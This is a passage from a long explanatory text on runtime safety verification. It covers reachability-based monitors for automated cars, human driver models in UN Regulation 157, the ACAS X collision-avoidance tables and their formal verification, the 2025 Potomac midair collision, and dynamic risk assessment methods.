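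In *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023), Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal tried to derive bounds on road users' behavior from recorded traffic. They used almost three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen, with 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and took the largest value of each property as its bound. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the hardest braking by the vehicle ahead was 2.0 m/s².

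That figure would be dangerously low as b_max. If the car ahead could brake at only 2 m/s² and the car behind at 4 m/s², a gap of about 2 m would be enough at 20 m/s. (The RSS formula returns zero here, because its proof assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear one.) The video contains no hard braking because hard braking is rare. If one driver in a thousand brakes hard, a sample of 328 will contain no such driver about 72% of the time. Certad and colleagues warn that their three cases of a pedestrian walking ahead of a car are too few to be representative, but the same caution applies to the larger samples, because they record ordinary traffic and b_max has to cover emergencies.

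Assuming the largest value ever recorded would make a car too cautious. The literature review that accompanies the standard lists average walking speeds of about 1.5 m/s, joggers at up to 4.0 m/s, a jaywalker at 4.6 m/s and a maximum of 12.4 m/s for a running pedestrian, which is about as fast as the world's best sprinters. A car that expected every person on the pavement to run into the road at that speed could hardly drive through a town.

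### Checking every legal movement

RSS describes a situation by distances along and across the lane. Set-based online verification instead uses the reachable sets from the theory of safe sets to compute the areas of road that other road users could occupy. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) demonstrated the method in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. A group at the Technical University of Munich then developed it for city traffic.

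The model's bounds on what people and other vehicles will do come from traffic law and physical limits. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) aim for "legal safety", which means the car never causes an accident as long as everyone else follows the traffic rules. They assume that others may do anything legal, however unlikely.

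These sets grow quickly. Suppose another car is travelling at 10 m/s, can brake or accelerate at 5 m/s² and stays below 13.9 m/s (50 km/h). After one second, it could be anywhere on a 5 m stretch of road. After two seconds the stretch is 16 m long, and after five seconds 58 m. If the monitor required a plan to avoid all of these stretches for its whole duration, it would reject most ordinary driving.

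Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, solve this by verifying only the beginning of the plan and attaching an escape to it. In each planning cycle:

1. The main controller proposes a path, usually based on what others will most likely do.
2. The monitor computes every area that others could legally occupy at each moment.
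3. It finds the last point on the proposed path from which the car could still escape.
4. From that point, it plans a fallback that avoids all the occupied areas and ends in a state that is safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a permitted place. It tries braking first, and swerving into another lane if braking is not enough.
5. If this succeeds, the car may follow the path up to that point. If it fails, the car keeps to the last plan that passed, including its fallback.

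The proof follows the same pattern as the one for Simplex. The car starts at a standstill, which is safe, and from then on it always has a verified fallback maneuver.

*SanDRA* (2025) applies the same check to driving decisions made by a large language model, which nobody could verify. It uses the most likely movements of other cars to remove options that would break traffic rules, and the full reachable sets to remove options that could lead to a collision. It computes fallbacks in parallel.

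### What the test cars did

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues tested their method in simulations of critical scenes, built from data recorded on drives through city traffic (Technical University of Munich (TUM), 2020). The simulated car carried out only safe plans, even when its main controller had no information about other road users. The tests show that the software can handle realistic scenes, but the recorded road users could not react to the simulated car.

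Pek and Althoff also tested their version in a BMW 7 Series. The car stayed safe in all 127 driving experiments, three of which they describe.

| Experiment | What the main controller did | What the fallback did |
|---|---|---|
| Foam car standing in the lane | Tried to reach random speeds and weaved from side to side, without reacting to the obstacle | Braked from about 10 m/s and stopped directly in front of it |
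| Simulated car that cut in from 45 m ahead and braked hard | Kept driving at 12.6 m/s | Swerved onto the shoulder, with a sideways acceleration of 4.1 m/s² |
| Foam pedestrian, with simulated movement into the road at 1.5 m/s | Accelerated towards 13.9 m/s | Swerved into the next lane at 12.2 m/s, then braked to a stop |

The checks took between 13 and 26 milliseconds. The tests are good evidence that a real car can compute these fallbacks in time and then drive them, which earlier work had shown mainly in theory. They don't show whether real road users stay within the assumed bounds, because the other road users in the tests were either made of foam or simulated, and simulated ones keep to whatever limits the experimenters set.

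A second study used real traffic to measure how often the monitor would intervene. On 13 March 2019, people drove the BMW four times along a 17 km route between Unterschleißheim and Munich in afternoon commuter traffic. Pek and Althoff then ran the recordings through the monitor, treating the human driver as the main controller. They report results for the drive with the most interventions, in which the monitor verified 6,056 of 6,157 situations (98.36%) and would have switched to the fallback in the other 101.

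They examined each of the 101 by hand and judged just under half to be justified. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Reason for the intervention | Number of checks |
|---|---|
| Justified: the driver was too close to the car ahead | 26 |
| Justified: too much uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 |
| Justified: a pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 |
| Unjustified: the model lacked right-of-way rules | 33 |
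| Unjustified: the software failed to find a fallback that existed | 14 |
| Unjustified: a car drove off the edge of the map | 7 |

The missing right-of-way rules led to a nuisance activation, for example, when the BMW turned right while an oncoming car was waiting to turn left. The model allowed either car to go first. Adding the rule that the car turning left must give way would prevent the activation, but the monitor would then rely on the other driver obeying it.

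A drive took about 23 minutes, so the checks came roughly every fifth of a second and the 54 unjustified ones add up to about 12 seconds. The longest single episode lasted 1.75 s and would have slowed the car by 30%. This is far better than the two unnecessary climbs an hour that a pilot would face in the Cessna study, because a brief reduction in speed is easy to miss. But the monitor never braked on this route, so the study could not show how drivers behind would have reacted.

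Later tests have extended the method from collisions to traffic rules. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (2024) reports a test on EDGAR, a Volkswagen research van whose main controller did not account for traffic rules and would have driven over a stop line. The monitor repaired the plan, and the van stopped at the line. It waited about 5 s instead of the required 3 s because processing the sensor data slowed the whole chain of software. The delay was harmless there, but if a car ahead braked, the same delay would use up part of the response time that the guarantee assumes.

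### Which collisions should a car be able to avoid?

A model of how people behave can also be used to judge an automated car. UN Regulation 157, the rule for cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorways, forbids collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. It offers models of a competent and careful human driver for determining which collisions are preventable. If the modelled driver would have avoided a crash, the automated car should have avoided it too.

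In the regulation's first model, the driver notices a car cutting in once its centre has drifted 0.375 m from the middle of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 s to judge the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 s to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

If the other car is 10 m/s slower, the gap shrinks by 11.5 m before the driver brakes, by 5.5 m while the braking builds up and by 3.9 m until the speeds match. The driver therefore needs a gap of about 21 m when the drift becomes visible. If the gap is smaller, the model classifies the collision as unavoidable.

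The regulation also has a formula for cut-ins. The car must avoid the collision if the time left before impact, when the other vehicle enters the lane, is more than v_rel/(2·6 m/s²) + 0.35 s, where v_rel is the difference in speed. This corresponds to responding after 0.35 s and braking at 6 m/s². The requirement applies only if the other vehicle's movement was visible for at least 0.72 s before it entered the lane. At a speed difference of 10 m/s, the formula gives 1.18 s, or a gap of 11.8 m. The gap shrinks by 7.2 m during the 0.72 s before that, so it was 19 m at the start of that period. This is slightly stricter than the human model's 21 m.

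A computer with the same brakes and a delay of 0.3 s could do better than either, needing only about 12.5 m. If such a car hit someone who cut in at 15 m, it would still pass both tests, even though it could have stopped. A human benchmark prevents automated cars from being worse than careful people in these situations, but it gives manufacturers no reason to use the machine's faster reactions.

The second driver model in the regulation came from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It grades risk on a scale from safe to unsafe and brakes in proportion, so its driver may begin slowing gently before a threat is clear, when the first model's driver has not yet reacted. The centre's researchers compared it with the first model, the cut-in formula and RSS in simulated motorway conflicts.

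The choice matters because a crash that counts as a failure under one model may count as bad luck under another. RSS requires the longest distances. With the first set of parameters, a car at 25 m/s must stay 87 m behind one at 15 m/s, because the slower car might also brake at 8 m/s² after moving in. But under RSS, the rear car is not at fault for a gap that someone else has just closed. It only has to respond properly, and it can still crash when it does. Simulations can show which crashes would be excused under each model, but not which model is right, since that depends on how much care society wants to demand.

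### Too cautious, or not cautious enough?

Critics usually complain that worst-case models make machines too cautious. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe an extreme case, a car that changes lanes only if this affects no one else. In dense traffic, it would never change lanes. Even milder caution can be dangerous if drivers behind do not expect it.

Part of the caution comes from the fallback. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains that a comfortable fallback takes longer, so the monitor has to predict other road users further ahead. From 50 km/h, braking at 2 m/s² takes about 7 s, by which time the other car in the earlier example could be anywhere in an 86 m stretch of road. Braking at 4 m/s² takes about 3.5 s, which shortens that stretch to 37 m. The paper uses 4 m/s², which passengers will notice but which lets the car drive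 more normally. This seems sensible, since the car rarely has to carry out the fallback.

Planning can reduce the caution further. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that prepare for several outcomes at once. If the car in the next lane might cut in, the planner finds one path for the next moment that suits both cases, with a separate continuation for each. The car does not need to brake until it detects whether the other car is cutting in. The Munich method has a similar advantage because it commits only to the verified beginning of a plan. Its 98.36% is the best evidence here that a worst-case monitor need not be overly cautious, although the figure comes from one route, on an afternoon when people were driving.

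The opposite objection is that people break rules. Scimex's *Self-driving cars drive more safely with new algorithm* reports the researchers' caveat that the Munich method works only if human drivers drive legally. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm*, Benjamin Heydecker, a transport researcher at University College London, says the protection applies only in "certain specified road and traffic environments". Pek and Althoff similarly argue that RSS cannot give strong guarantees because it assumes that others follow common-sense rules. Their own method assumes that others follow legal rules, which people also break, so the two differ only in degree.

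Defenders have two replies. The first is that the prediction software can adjust when it detects someone misbehaving, for example by no longer expecting a driver to obey a rule that the driver is already breaking. This helps with a car that has been speeding for several seconds, but much less with one that suddenly runs a red light. The second is that if a crash happens anyway, the manufacturer can show that someone else broke the rules. That may protect the company in court, but it doesn't prevent injuries to people in the other car.

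Some people exceed the model's bounds without doing anything unusual. In the BMW tests, the model assumed that pedestrians move at no more than 2 m/s. A child running at 4 m/s crosses a 3.5 m lane in under 0.9 s, half the minimum time the model assumes. The designers could raise the assumed maximum near schools and keep it lower elsewhere, but the car would then drive more slowly where children are likely. I think this is better than using one maximum for every street, though it requires the car to have the locations of schools.

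The most serious objection is that all these methods start from a list of nearby people and vehicles, which may be incomplete. Pek and Althoff assume that the sensors detect every obstacle as soon as it comes into view. They allow for errors in measured positions, and other versions of the method account for areas the sensors cannot see. But if the software misclassifies a pedestrian as a shadow, it computes no reachable set for that person, and the monitor may verify a plan that would hit them.

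The Munich researchers told Tech Briefs that this is a separate problem, because their software makes the planning safe while perception and control need their own assurance. For perception, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using at least two independent sensing systems to detect every object. They aim for one fatality in a billion hours of driving, and calculate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate the sensing. Like the earlier calculation for a controller and its monitor, this one assumes that the systems fail independently, but heavy rain or an unfamiliar kind of vehicle could confuse both at once.

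## What changes when the model uses probabilities instead of worst cases?

A worst-case model of traffic covers every movement that others could make within stated bounds, however unlikely. A probabilistic model also estimates how likely each movement is, so designers can weigh the harm an intervention might prevent against the disruption it causes. The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), a family of systems that help aircraft avoid each other, works this way.

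The F-16's ground collision system takes over the controls, but on an airliner ACAS X only gives the pilots instructions. Its model therefore has to predict how those pilots will respond as well as what the other aircraft will do.

### The rules that ACAS X replaces

Midair collisions killed 144 people over San Diego in 1978 and 82 over Cerritos, California, in 1986. Congress then required large aircraft to carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which is now mandatory on large airliners worldwide. TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines and estimates when the aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will be then. If both numbers are small, it alerts the pilots.

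The first alert is a traffic advisory, a spoken "Traffic, traffic" that prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the threat grows, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. To choose one, TCAS simulates a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming the pilot reacts after five seconds. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the mildest instruction in that direction that gives enough separation.

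This works well when people behave as the rules assume. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites simulations in which TCAS cut the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carried it, and about 62 when both did and their pilots obeyed. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, one crew followed a controller's instructions to descend despite a TCAS advisory to climb. The other crew had a TCAS advisory to descend. TCAS did not reverse it when the first aircraft failed to climb, and the two aircraft collided.

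TCAS also alerts too often. Just over half of the resolution advisories recorded in the United States over several years went to aircraft deliberately passing 500 feet apart vertically while the pilots kept each other in sight. Changing one rule to remove such alerts can affect many other situations, so the developers of ACAS X replaced the rules with a table that a computer optimises.

### From costs to a table

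The table comes from a Markov decision process, a model of a sequence of choices with uncertain results. The model specifies the states, the actions available in each, the probability of each next state, and a penalty for each action or outcome. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the aircraft reached that state.

In ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, a state has five variables: the height difference between the two aircraft, the climb rate of each, the time until they are too close horizontally, and the current advisory. Reducing all horizontal movement to a single time keeps the table small. The drone version, ACAS Xu, can also advise turns and uses seven variables to do so, according to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026).

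In the model, the other aircraft accelerates up or down at random, with small accelerations more likely than large ones, and the pilot's reaction time is also random. A near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, carries a large penalty. Issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory carries a much smaller one.

The expected total cost of taking action a in state s is

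Q(s,a) = C(s,a) + Σ T(s'|s,a)·min Q(s',a').

C is the immediate cost, and T is the probability that the next state will be s'. The minimum selects the lowest-cost action in that next state, and the sum averages over all possible next states. Reachability analysis also works backwards from harm, but it calculates the worst margin along the best available path rather than an average cost.

The computer starts at the moment of possible collision, where the penalties are known, and works backward, filling in the table one time step at a time. This method, dynamic programming, accounts for every possible sequence of events without listing them. In 2012 the calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

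### When does an alert pay?

Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 1, an alert carries a penalty of 0.01, and the system has only one chance to alert. If it stays silent, the expected penalty equals the probability of a collision. An alert adds 0.01, so it reduces the expected penalty only if it lowers the collision probability by more than one percentage point.

| Collision risk if silent | Collision risk after an alert | Cost of silence | Cost of alerting | Cheaper choice |
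|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.5% | 0.030 | 0.015 | Alert |
| 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.008 | 0.011 | Silence |
| 90% | 89.5% | 0.900 | 0.905 | Silence |

In the second row, the system does not alert, even though an alert would remove seven-eighths of the risk. In the third, it is too late for an alert to help much. With these penalties, the designers would accept up to 100 alerts to prevent one collision. If they cut the penalty for an alert to 0.001, the system would alert in the second row too.

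With more time, the system can also wait. Suppose the aircraft are at nearly the same height, and it is unclear which will end up higher. An alert now costs 0.01 and leaves a 4% risk of collision, because the system may pick the wrong direction, so the total is 0.05. If it waits a second, there is a 70% chance that the aircraft drift apart, leaving an expected cost of 0.001. There is a 30% chance that a clear conflict develops, in which the best alert has a total cost of 0.03. The recursion gives

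Q(wait) = 0 + 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.0097.

Waiting reduces the penalty by a factor of about five. The real optimisation produces the same kind of delay. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that this surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

### Looking up the answer in flight

The aircraft carries the finished table and consults it once a second. Because its sensors are imperfect, the system works with a set of possible states and a probability for each. For example, it might assign a 60% probability to the other aircraft being above and 40% to it being below. The system looks up the costs for each state and averages them, weighted by probability.

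| Action | Cost if the other aircraft is above | Cost if it is below | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.128 |
| Descend | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.092 |
| No advisory | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.060 |

A system that used only the most likely position would tell the pilot to descend. ACAS X would wait for better measurements.

Some requirements are hard to build into the table, so the system adds penalties during the look-up, for example for descending close to the ground. If two equipped aircraft meet, one chooses first and sends a message such as "do not climb", and the other then adds a large penalty to climbing.

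### Where the probabilities come from

Developers test these systems on encounter models, which generate realistic pairs of flight paths. An early model used 1,683 encounters recorded at 12 radar sites, while a later one used 427,367 from 134 sites, according to Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008). The models that developers prepared before ACAS X used nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States. One part of such a model samples a starting situation, and another moves the aircraft forward in time. Both preserve links between variables, such as the tendency of aircraft at higher altitudes to fly faster.

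Developers need simulation because mid-air collisions, like road deaths, are so rare that comparing systems in service would take too long. Katz and colleagues put the rate for jet airliners at about one in 650 million flight hours, which is roughly one every nine years at today's 75 million hours a year. But the simulations use encounter models based on traffic recorded by radar. For new kinds of aircraft, developers may have too little data and have to rely on expert judgement.

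In the 2012 simulations, the risk ratio for near mid-air collisions was 0.0896 with TCAS and 0.0480 with an early ACAS X. This means that of every 1,000 near collisions that would happen without either system, about 90 would remain with TCAS and 48 with ACAS X, or 46% fewer. ACAS X also had a 40% lower overall alert rate, but the results varied with the situation.

| Simulated situation | TCAS advisories | ACAS X advisories | Change |
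|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft passing 500 feet apart vertically | 42,079 | 18,598 | −56% |
| Aircraft passing 1,000 feet apart vertically | 2,023 | 444 | −78% |
| Approaches to parallel runways | 7,580 | 10,363 | +37% |

The increase on parallel approaches occurred because the developers had left these approaches out of the model when they optimised the table, so the system treated aircraft flying side by side to neighbouring runways as threats. The improvements elsewhere may be somewhat overstated, because the team tested ACAS X on the same collections of encounters it had used to tune the system over six rounds.

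*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports a later comparison on several simulated data sets, in which ACAS X was also safer than TCAS and issued fewer alerts. The US standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018.

Flight tests of ACAS Xa are good evidence about the equipment and about what pilots will accept, but there were too few flights to measure the risk of collision. In two series of tests, crews flew 279 scripted encounters, which exposed performance problems and gave the developers data for checking their simulations. Pilots then flew with the system across the United States for nine months, which led to changes in the traffic advisories and in the software that tracks other aircraft.

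### Checking 648 billion situations

Simulations sample encounters, so they can miss a bad entry in the table. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked with the developers to search a version called run 13 systematically for bad entries.

Researchers first calculated a safe region for each advisory: the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows it will avoid a near mid-air collision. They then used a theorem prover to verify these regions. The proof assumes perfect measurements, another aircraft that flies in a straight line at constant speed, and a pilot who doesn't turn and who responds within a stated delay and with at least a stated acceleration. The proof holds for any advisory table, so engineers can reuse it when the table changes.

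A computer then compared the regions with the table's advice at all 648,591,384,375 combinations of its grid values. If pilots respond after three seconds, about 15.2 billion of these combinations (2.3%) are counterexamples, where the table's advice is potentially unsafe and a safe alternative exists. The other 97.7% is not a safety rate, because it includes cases where no single advisory would be safe. The grid also includes many situations that aircraft rarely or never meet, so the 2.3% doesn't measure the share of flights in danger.

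Some of the unsafe advice was "do not climb". In one case, the other aircraft is 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet higher. It is descending at 3,000 feet per minute while the pilot's own aircraft climbs at the same rate, and the horizontal gap closes at 180 feet per second. If both aircraft continue at these rates, they reach the same height well before the horizontal gap closes, and are about 1,000 feet apart vertically when they pass. If the pilot obeys the advisory, the climbing aircraft levels off in the other's path, and they pass only 67 feet apart. Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to a poor estimate of the time until the aircraft would pass, and the developers began to improve that estimate.

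In other cases, the table gave no advisory when an immediate one would have been safer. In one, the other aircraft is 150 feet away horizontally and 1,000 feet above, descending at 3,000 feet per minute. If the pilot starts to climb during the next second, even an instruction to descend comes too late to prevent a violation. The aircraft then pass 99.84 feet apart vertically, just under the 100-foot minimum.

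### Why an optimal table can contain unsafe advice

Dynamic programming finds the policy with the lowest average penalty under a given model. That policy allows a small risk of collision if avoiding the risk would require too many alerts, as in the second row of the alert example. A proof that covers all behaviour within an assumption can't allow that risk in return for fewer alerts, so the two methods will sometimes give different results even when neither contains an error.

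The model is also an approximation. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) describes how the optimisation approximates the aircraft's motion on a grid and the system interpolates between grid points in flight. Interpolation can produce advice that is not the best choice at any of the surrounding points. If the single number for horizontal timing is wrong, as it was in the "do not climb" case, the table gives advice that is right for a different situation from the one the aircraft is in.

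Some counterexamples are false alarms because the comparison assumes that the pilot follows one advisory forever, while the real system can strengthen or reverse it a few seconds later. Jeannin, Ghorbal and Kouskoulas later adapted the proof to allow for follow-up advisories.

Jeannin and colleagues suggested combining the two methods. Developers could penalise advice outside the safe regions heavily enough to rule it out, either when they optimise the table or during the look-up. Alternatively, a final check could replace any unsafe advisory with a safe one. The table would still use probabilities to choose an advisory, and the check would act as a safety filter that allows only advisories proved safe. The guarantee would still cover only straight-line encounters with accurate measurements.

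### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, a regional jet landing at Reagan National Airport collided with a US Army helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, found failures in airspace design, oversight and risk management at the Federal Aviation Administration and the Army (*Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, 2026). A helicopter flying at the maximum height allowed on its route along the river's eastern shore would have passed only about 75 feet below a jet approaching the same runway.

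Collision avoidance equipment was the last layer of protection. The helicopter had none, although its crew carried tablets that could display traffic. The jet had TCAS, which gave a traffic advisory 19 seconds before the collision. Its crew were busy lining up with the runway, and their airline trained pilots not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone.

The jet was at about 450 feet when the traffic advisory sounded. No resolution advisory followed because TCAS suppresses them below 900 feet when an aircraft is descending, as Wagner (2026) explained to the board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*. The designers chose that limit to reduce nuisance alerts near airports. The board concluded that TCAS worked as designed and was ineffective (Homendy, 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*).

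The investigators asked MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which had developed much of ACAS X, to simulate the accident with other equipment. The laboratory ran each case at least 100 times with different sensor errors. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) reports how the equipment changed the risk of a near mid-air collision. About one in ten of these near collisions would be an actual collision.

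| Equipment in the simulation | Result |
|---|---|
| ACAS Xa on the jet, with today's height limits | Traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier, but no resolution advisory |
| TCAS on the jet, with resolution advisories down to 300 feet | Risk more than 65% lower |
| ACAS Xa on the jet, with resolution advisories down to 300 feet | Risk more than 90% lower |
| Draft helicopter version, ACAS Xr, with unchanged TCAS on the jet | Risk more than 50% lower |

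With ACAS Xa instead of TCAS, the jet's crew would therefore still not have received an instruction to climb or descend. ACAS Xa has the same height limits, so a fixed rule would have overridden any recommendation from the optimised table. Lowering those limits would have helped even with TCAS, and more with ACAS Xa.

The simulations assume that pilots ignore traffic advisories and obey every resolution advisory, normally after five seconds. They cover only this accident, so they cannot show how many landings a 300-foot limit would disrupt. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to study whether lower limits are feasible before requiring them.

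A simpler change, adding a traffic display to the jet, might also have helped. Many aircraft broadcast their satellite-derived positions, and a receiver with a suitable display can use these broadcasts to warn pilots. In another simulation, such a display gave its first warning 59 seconds before the collision and indicated where the crew should look.

In March 2025, among its first restrictions after the accident, the FAA removed the section of the helicopter route beside the airport and barred the use of certain runways during some helicopter flights. On 17 February 2026, the NTSB formally sent the FAA its recommendations (NTSB, 2026). They include requiring ACAS X on new and existing aircraft that must now carry TCAS, and ACAS Xr on helicopters in the busiest airspace once the ACAS Xr standard is finished. The NTSB cannot impose these rules itself.

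Congress was also considering new requirements. In December 2025, the Senate passed the ROTOR Act, which would put receivers for position broadcasts on more aircraft, according to *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026) by the pilots' union ALPA. On 26 February 2026, the NTSB objected that another bill, the ALERT Act, would not fully implement the board's recommendations.

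## Can a running system calculate its own risk?

ACAS X uses probabilities to choose an instruction for the pilots, but it never reports how dangerous the situation is. Other systems estimate their risk while they run, such as the expected number of collisions per minute, and use the estimate to adjust their behaviour. A car can slow down, a ship can take another route, and a truck can leave a longer gap. Engineers call this dynamic risk assessment.

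The main attraction of calculating risk at runtime is better performance. A car designed for the worst case has to treat every road as icy, while one that can assess the current road has to slow down only on ice. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, suggest that a car could use such an assessment to adjust its RSS following distance, instead of keeping the same parameters everywhere. The car would need to assess both how dangerous its surroundings are and what its sensors, its brakes and the systems it cooperates with can still do.

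### Turning a hazard analysis into a running model

Safety engineers often summarise a hazard analysis in a bow-tie diagram. The top event, at the centre, is the moment when the system loses control of a hazard, for example when a car approaches an obstacle too fast. Threats that can cause this event are on the left, and its possible consequences are on the right. The barriers between them either prevent the top event or keep it from ending in a crash.

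To turn the diagram into a calculation, engineers give each threat a rate and each barrier a probability of failing. Then

rate of top event = rate of threat × probability that every barrier before it fails.

If several threats can cause the same event, their contributions add up. Onboard monitors report conditions such as fog or a dirty lens, and the program uses the failure probabilities for those conditions.

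Suppose an obstacle appears in front of a car 0.1 times a minute. The car's perception system misses 1% of obstacles in clear air and 20% in fog. When it misses one, radar-triggered emergency braking fails 10% of the time, in fog or clear air. The designers have programmed the car to slow down if the top event's rate exceeds 0.005 a minute. At half speed, the car meets half as many obstacles per minute and has longer to detect each one, so assume it misses only 5% of them in fog.

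| Conditions | Top events per minute | Collisions per minute | Chance of a collision in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.6% |
| Fog | 0.02 | 0.002 | 11% |
| Fog, at half speed | 0.0025 | 0.00025 | 1.5% |

The last column is calculated as 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the collision rate and t is 60 minutes. The slower car takes twice as long to cover the same distance, so its risk over that distance is about 3%, still much less than the faster car's 11%.

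### ReSonAte

*ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) presents a model of this kind for a car in the CARLA driving simulator. The threats are pedestrians crossing the road and vehicles in the car's path. The first barrier is a neural network that drives the car using cameras, and the second is radar-based emergency braking.

The first barrier's failure probability depended on seven live inputs. Six came from detectors for blur and blockage on three cameras, and the seventh measured how unusual the scene was compared with the training images. To estimate each input's effect, the researchers ran 300 simulated scenarios in which a slow or stopped vehicle was the only threat. For a yes-or-no input, they estimated the failure probability as (k + 1)/(n + 2), where k is the number of failures in n scenes. For example, if a camera was blurred in 50 scenes and the barrier failed in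 12 of them, the estimate would be 13/52, or 25%. Adding 1 to k keeps the estimate above zero when a small sample contains no failures.

The researchers then compared the estimated collision rates with the actual collisions in 608 simulated runs with varying weather and camera faults. The estimates rose and fell with the number of collisions, but were too high when they exceeded about one collision a minute. They also fitted the results better than a fixed rate of 0.829 collisions a minute, even though the researchers had calculated that rate from the same results. The improvement was clear but modest. Log-likelihood, a measure of fit, was 30.9 higher with the live estimates, which means they made each run's result about 5% more probable on average.

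Each risk calculation took 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supplied its inputs lengthened the processing cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.7 m in the added time. A later paper, *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2022), describes storing the probabilities in lookup tables, but the monitors still have to run.

In a preliminary second test, a simulated underwater vehicle was following a pipeline when one of its thrusters weakened. The estimated probability of a collision rose to 25%, then fell to 15% after the vehicle redistributed the work among its thrusters. The researchers had not yet finished comparing these estimates with actual collisions.

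The CARLA results are weak evidence about a car that rarely crashes. The simulated car crashed about once every 72 seconds. By the US figures used earlier for test driving, human drivers have roughly one reported crash every half a million miles, so at 30 miles per hour the simulated car crashed nearly a million times as often. Hartsell and colleagues note that accidents in finished products often result from rare combinations of faults and conditions, which random sampling is unlikely to produce.

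### When barriers fail together

Multiplying the barriers' failure probabilities assumes that they fail independently, as in the earlier calculation for a controller and its monitor. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the counterexample of a slippery road, which can impair steering and braking at once.

Suppose steering and braking each fail 0.1% of the time on a dry road and 20% of the time on ice, and 5% of driving is on ice. On average, each fails about 1.1% of the time. Multiplying these averages gives a one in 8,300 chance that both fail in the same emergency. But on ice, both fail 4% of the time, so the true overall chance is one in 500, almost 17 times higher.

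A Bayesian network can correct this error. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and each effect has a table giving its probability for every combination of its causes. If the network includes ice as a cause of both failures, a report of ice raises both probabilities. ReSonAte can also account for shared causes that its monitors report. Neither method accounts for a shared cause that the engineers left out.

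ReSonAte makes a similar assumption when it combines several inputs for one barrier. With two inputs, the simplified formula is

P(success given both) = P(success given the first) × P(success given the second) / P(success overall).

Suppose a barrier works 90% of the time overall, 98% of the time when the first camera is clear, and 98% of the time when the second is clear. With both cameras clear, the formula gives 107%. A probability cannot exceed 100%, so the cameras cannot be independent in the way the formula assumes. Rain, for instance, would blur both cameras at once.

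Engineers can build a Bayesian network from safety analyses they already have. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) does this for the object detector of an automated parking system, using a hazard analysis and fault tree to identify the conditions that affect the detector. During operation, the network takes in current conditions and estimates how well the detector should perform and how uncertain that estimate is.

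### Two trucks that meet on the road

A truck saves fuel by driving close behind another, but how close it can safely drive depends partly on the other truck's brakes, sensors and radio. *Assuring Functional Safety in Open Systems of Systems* (Trapp, 2015) points out that safety standards require engineers to consider every mode of operation of all cooperating systems in advance. Engineers cannot do this if they do not know which trucks will meet.

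With conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, each manufacturer lists what its truck can guarantee and under which conditions, and safety experts check the list before the truck goes into service. When two trucks meet, their computers only need to check which conditions hold and combine the guarantees. *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities* (Reich, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) works through an example with a human driver in the leading truck and automatic speed control in the follower.

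| Truck | Guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Reports its speed at most 2 km/h too high | Wheel-speed sensors and engine-based speed calculation both work |
| Leader | Reports its speed at most 4 km/h too high | Engine-based speed calculation works |
| Follower | Keeps a safe distance at a short gap | Radio delay is under 300 ms, its own speed measurement works, and the leader guarantees 2 km/h |
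| Follower | Keeps a safe distance at a longer gap | As above, but the leader guarantees only 4 km/h |

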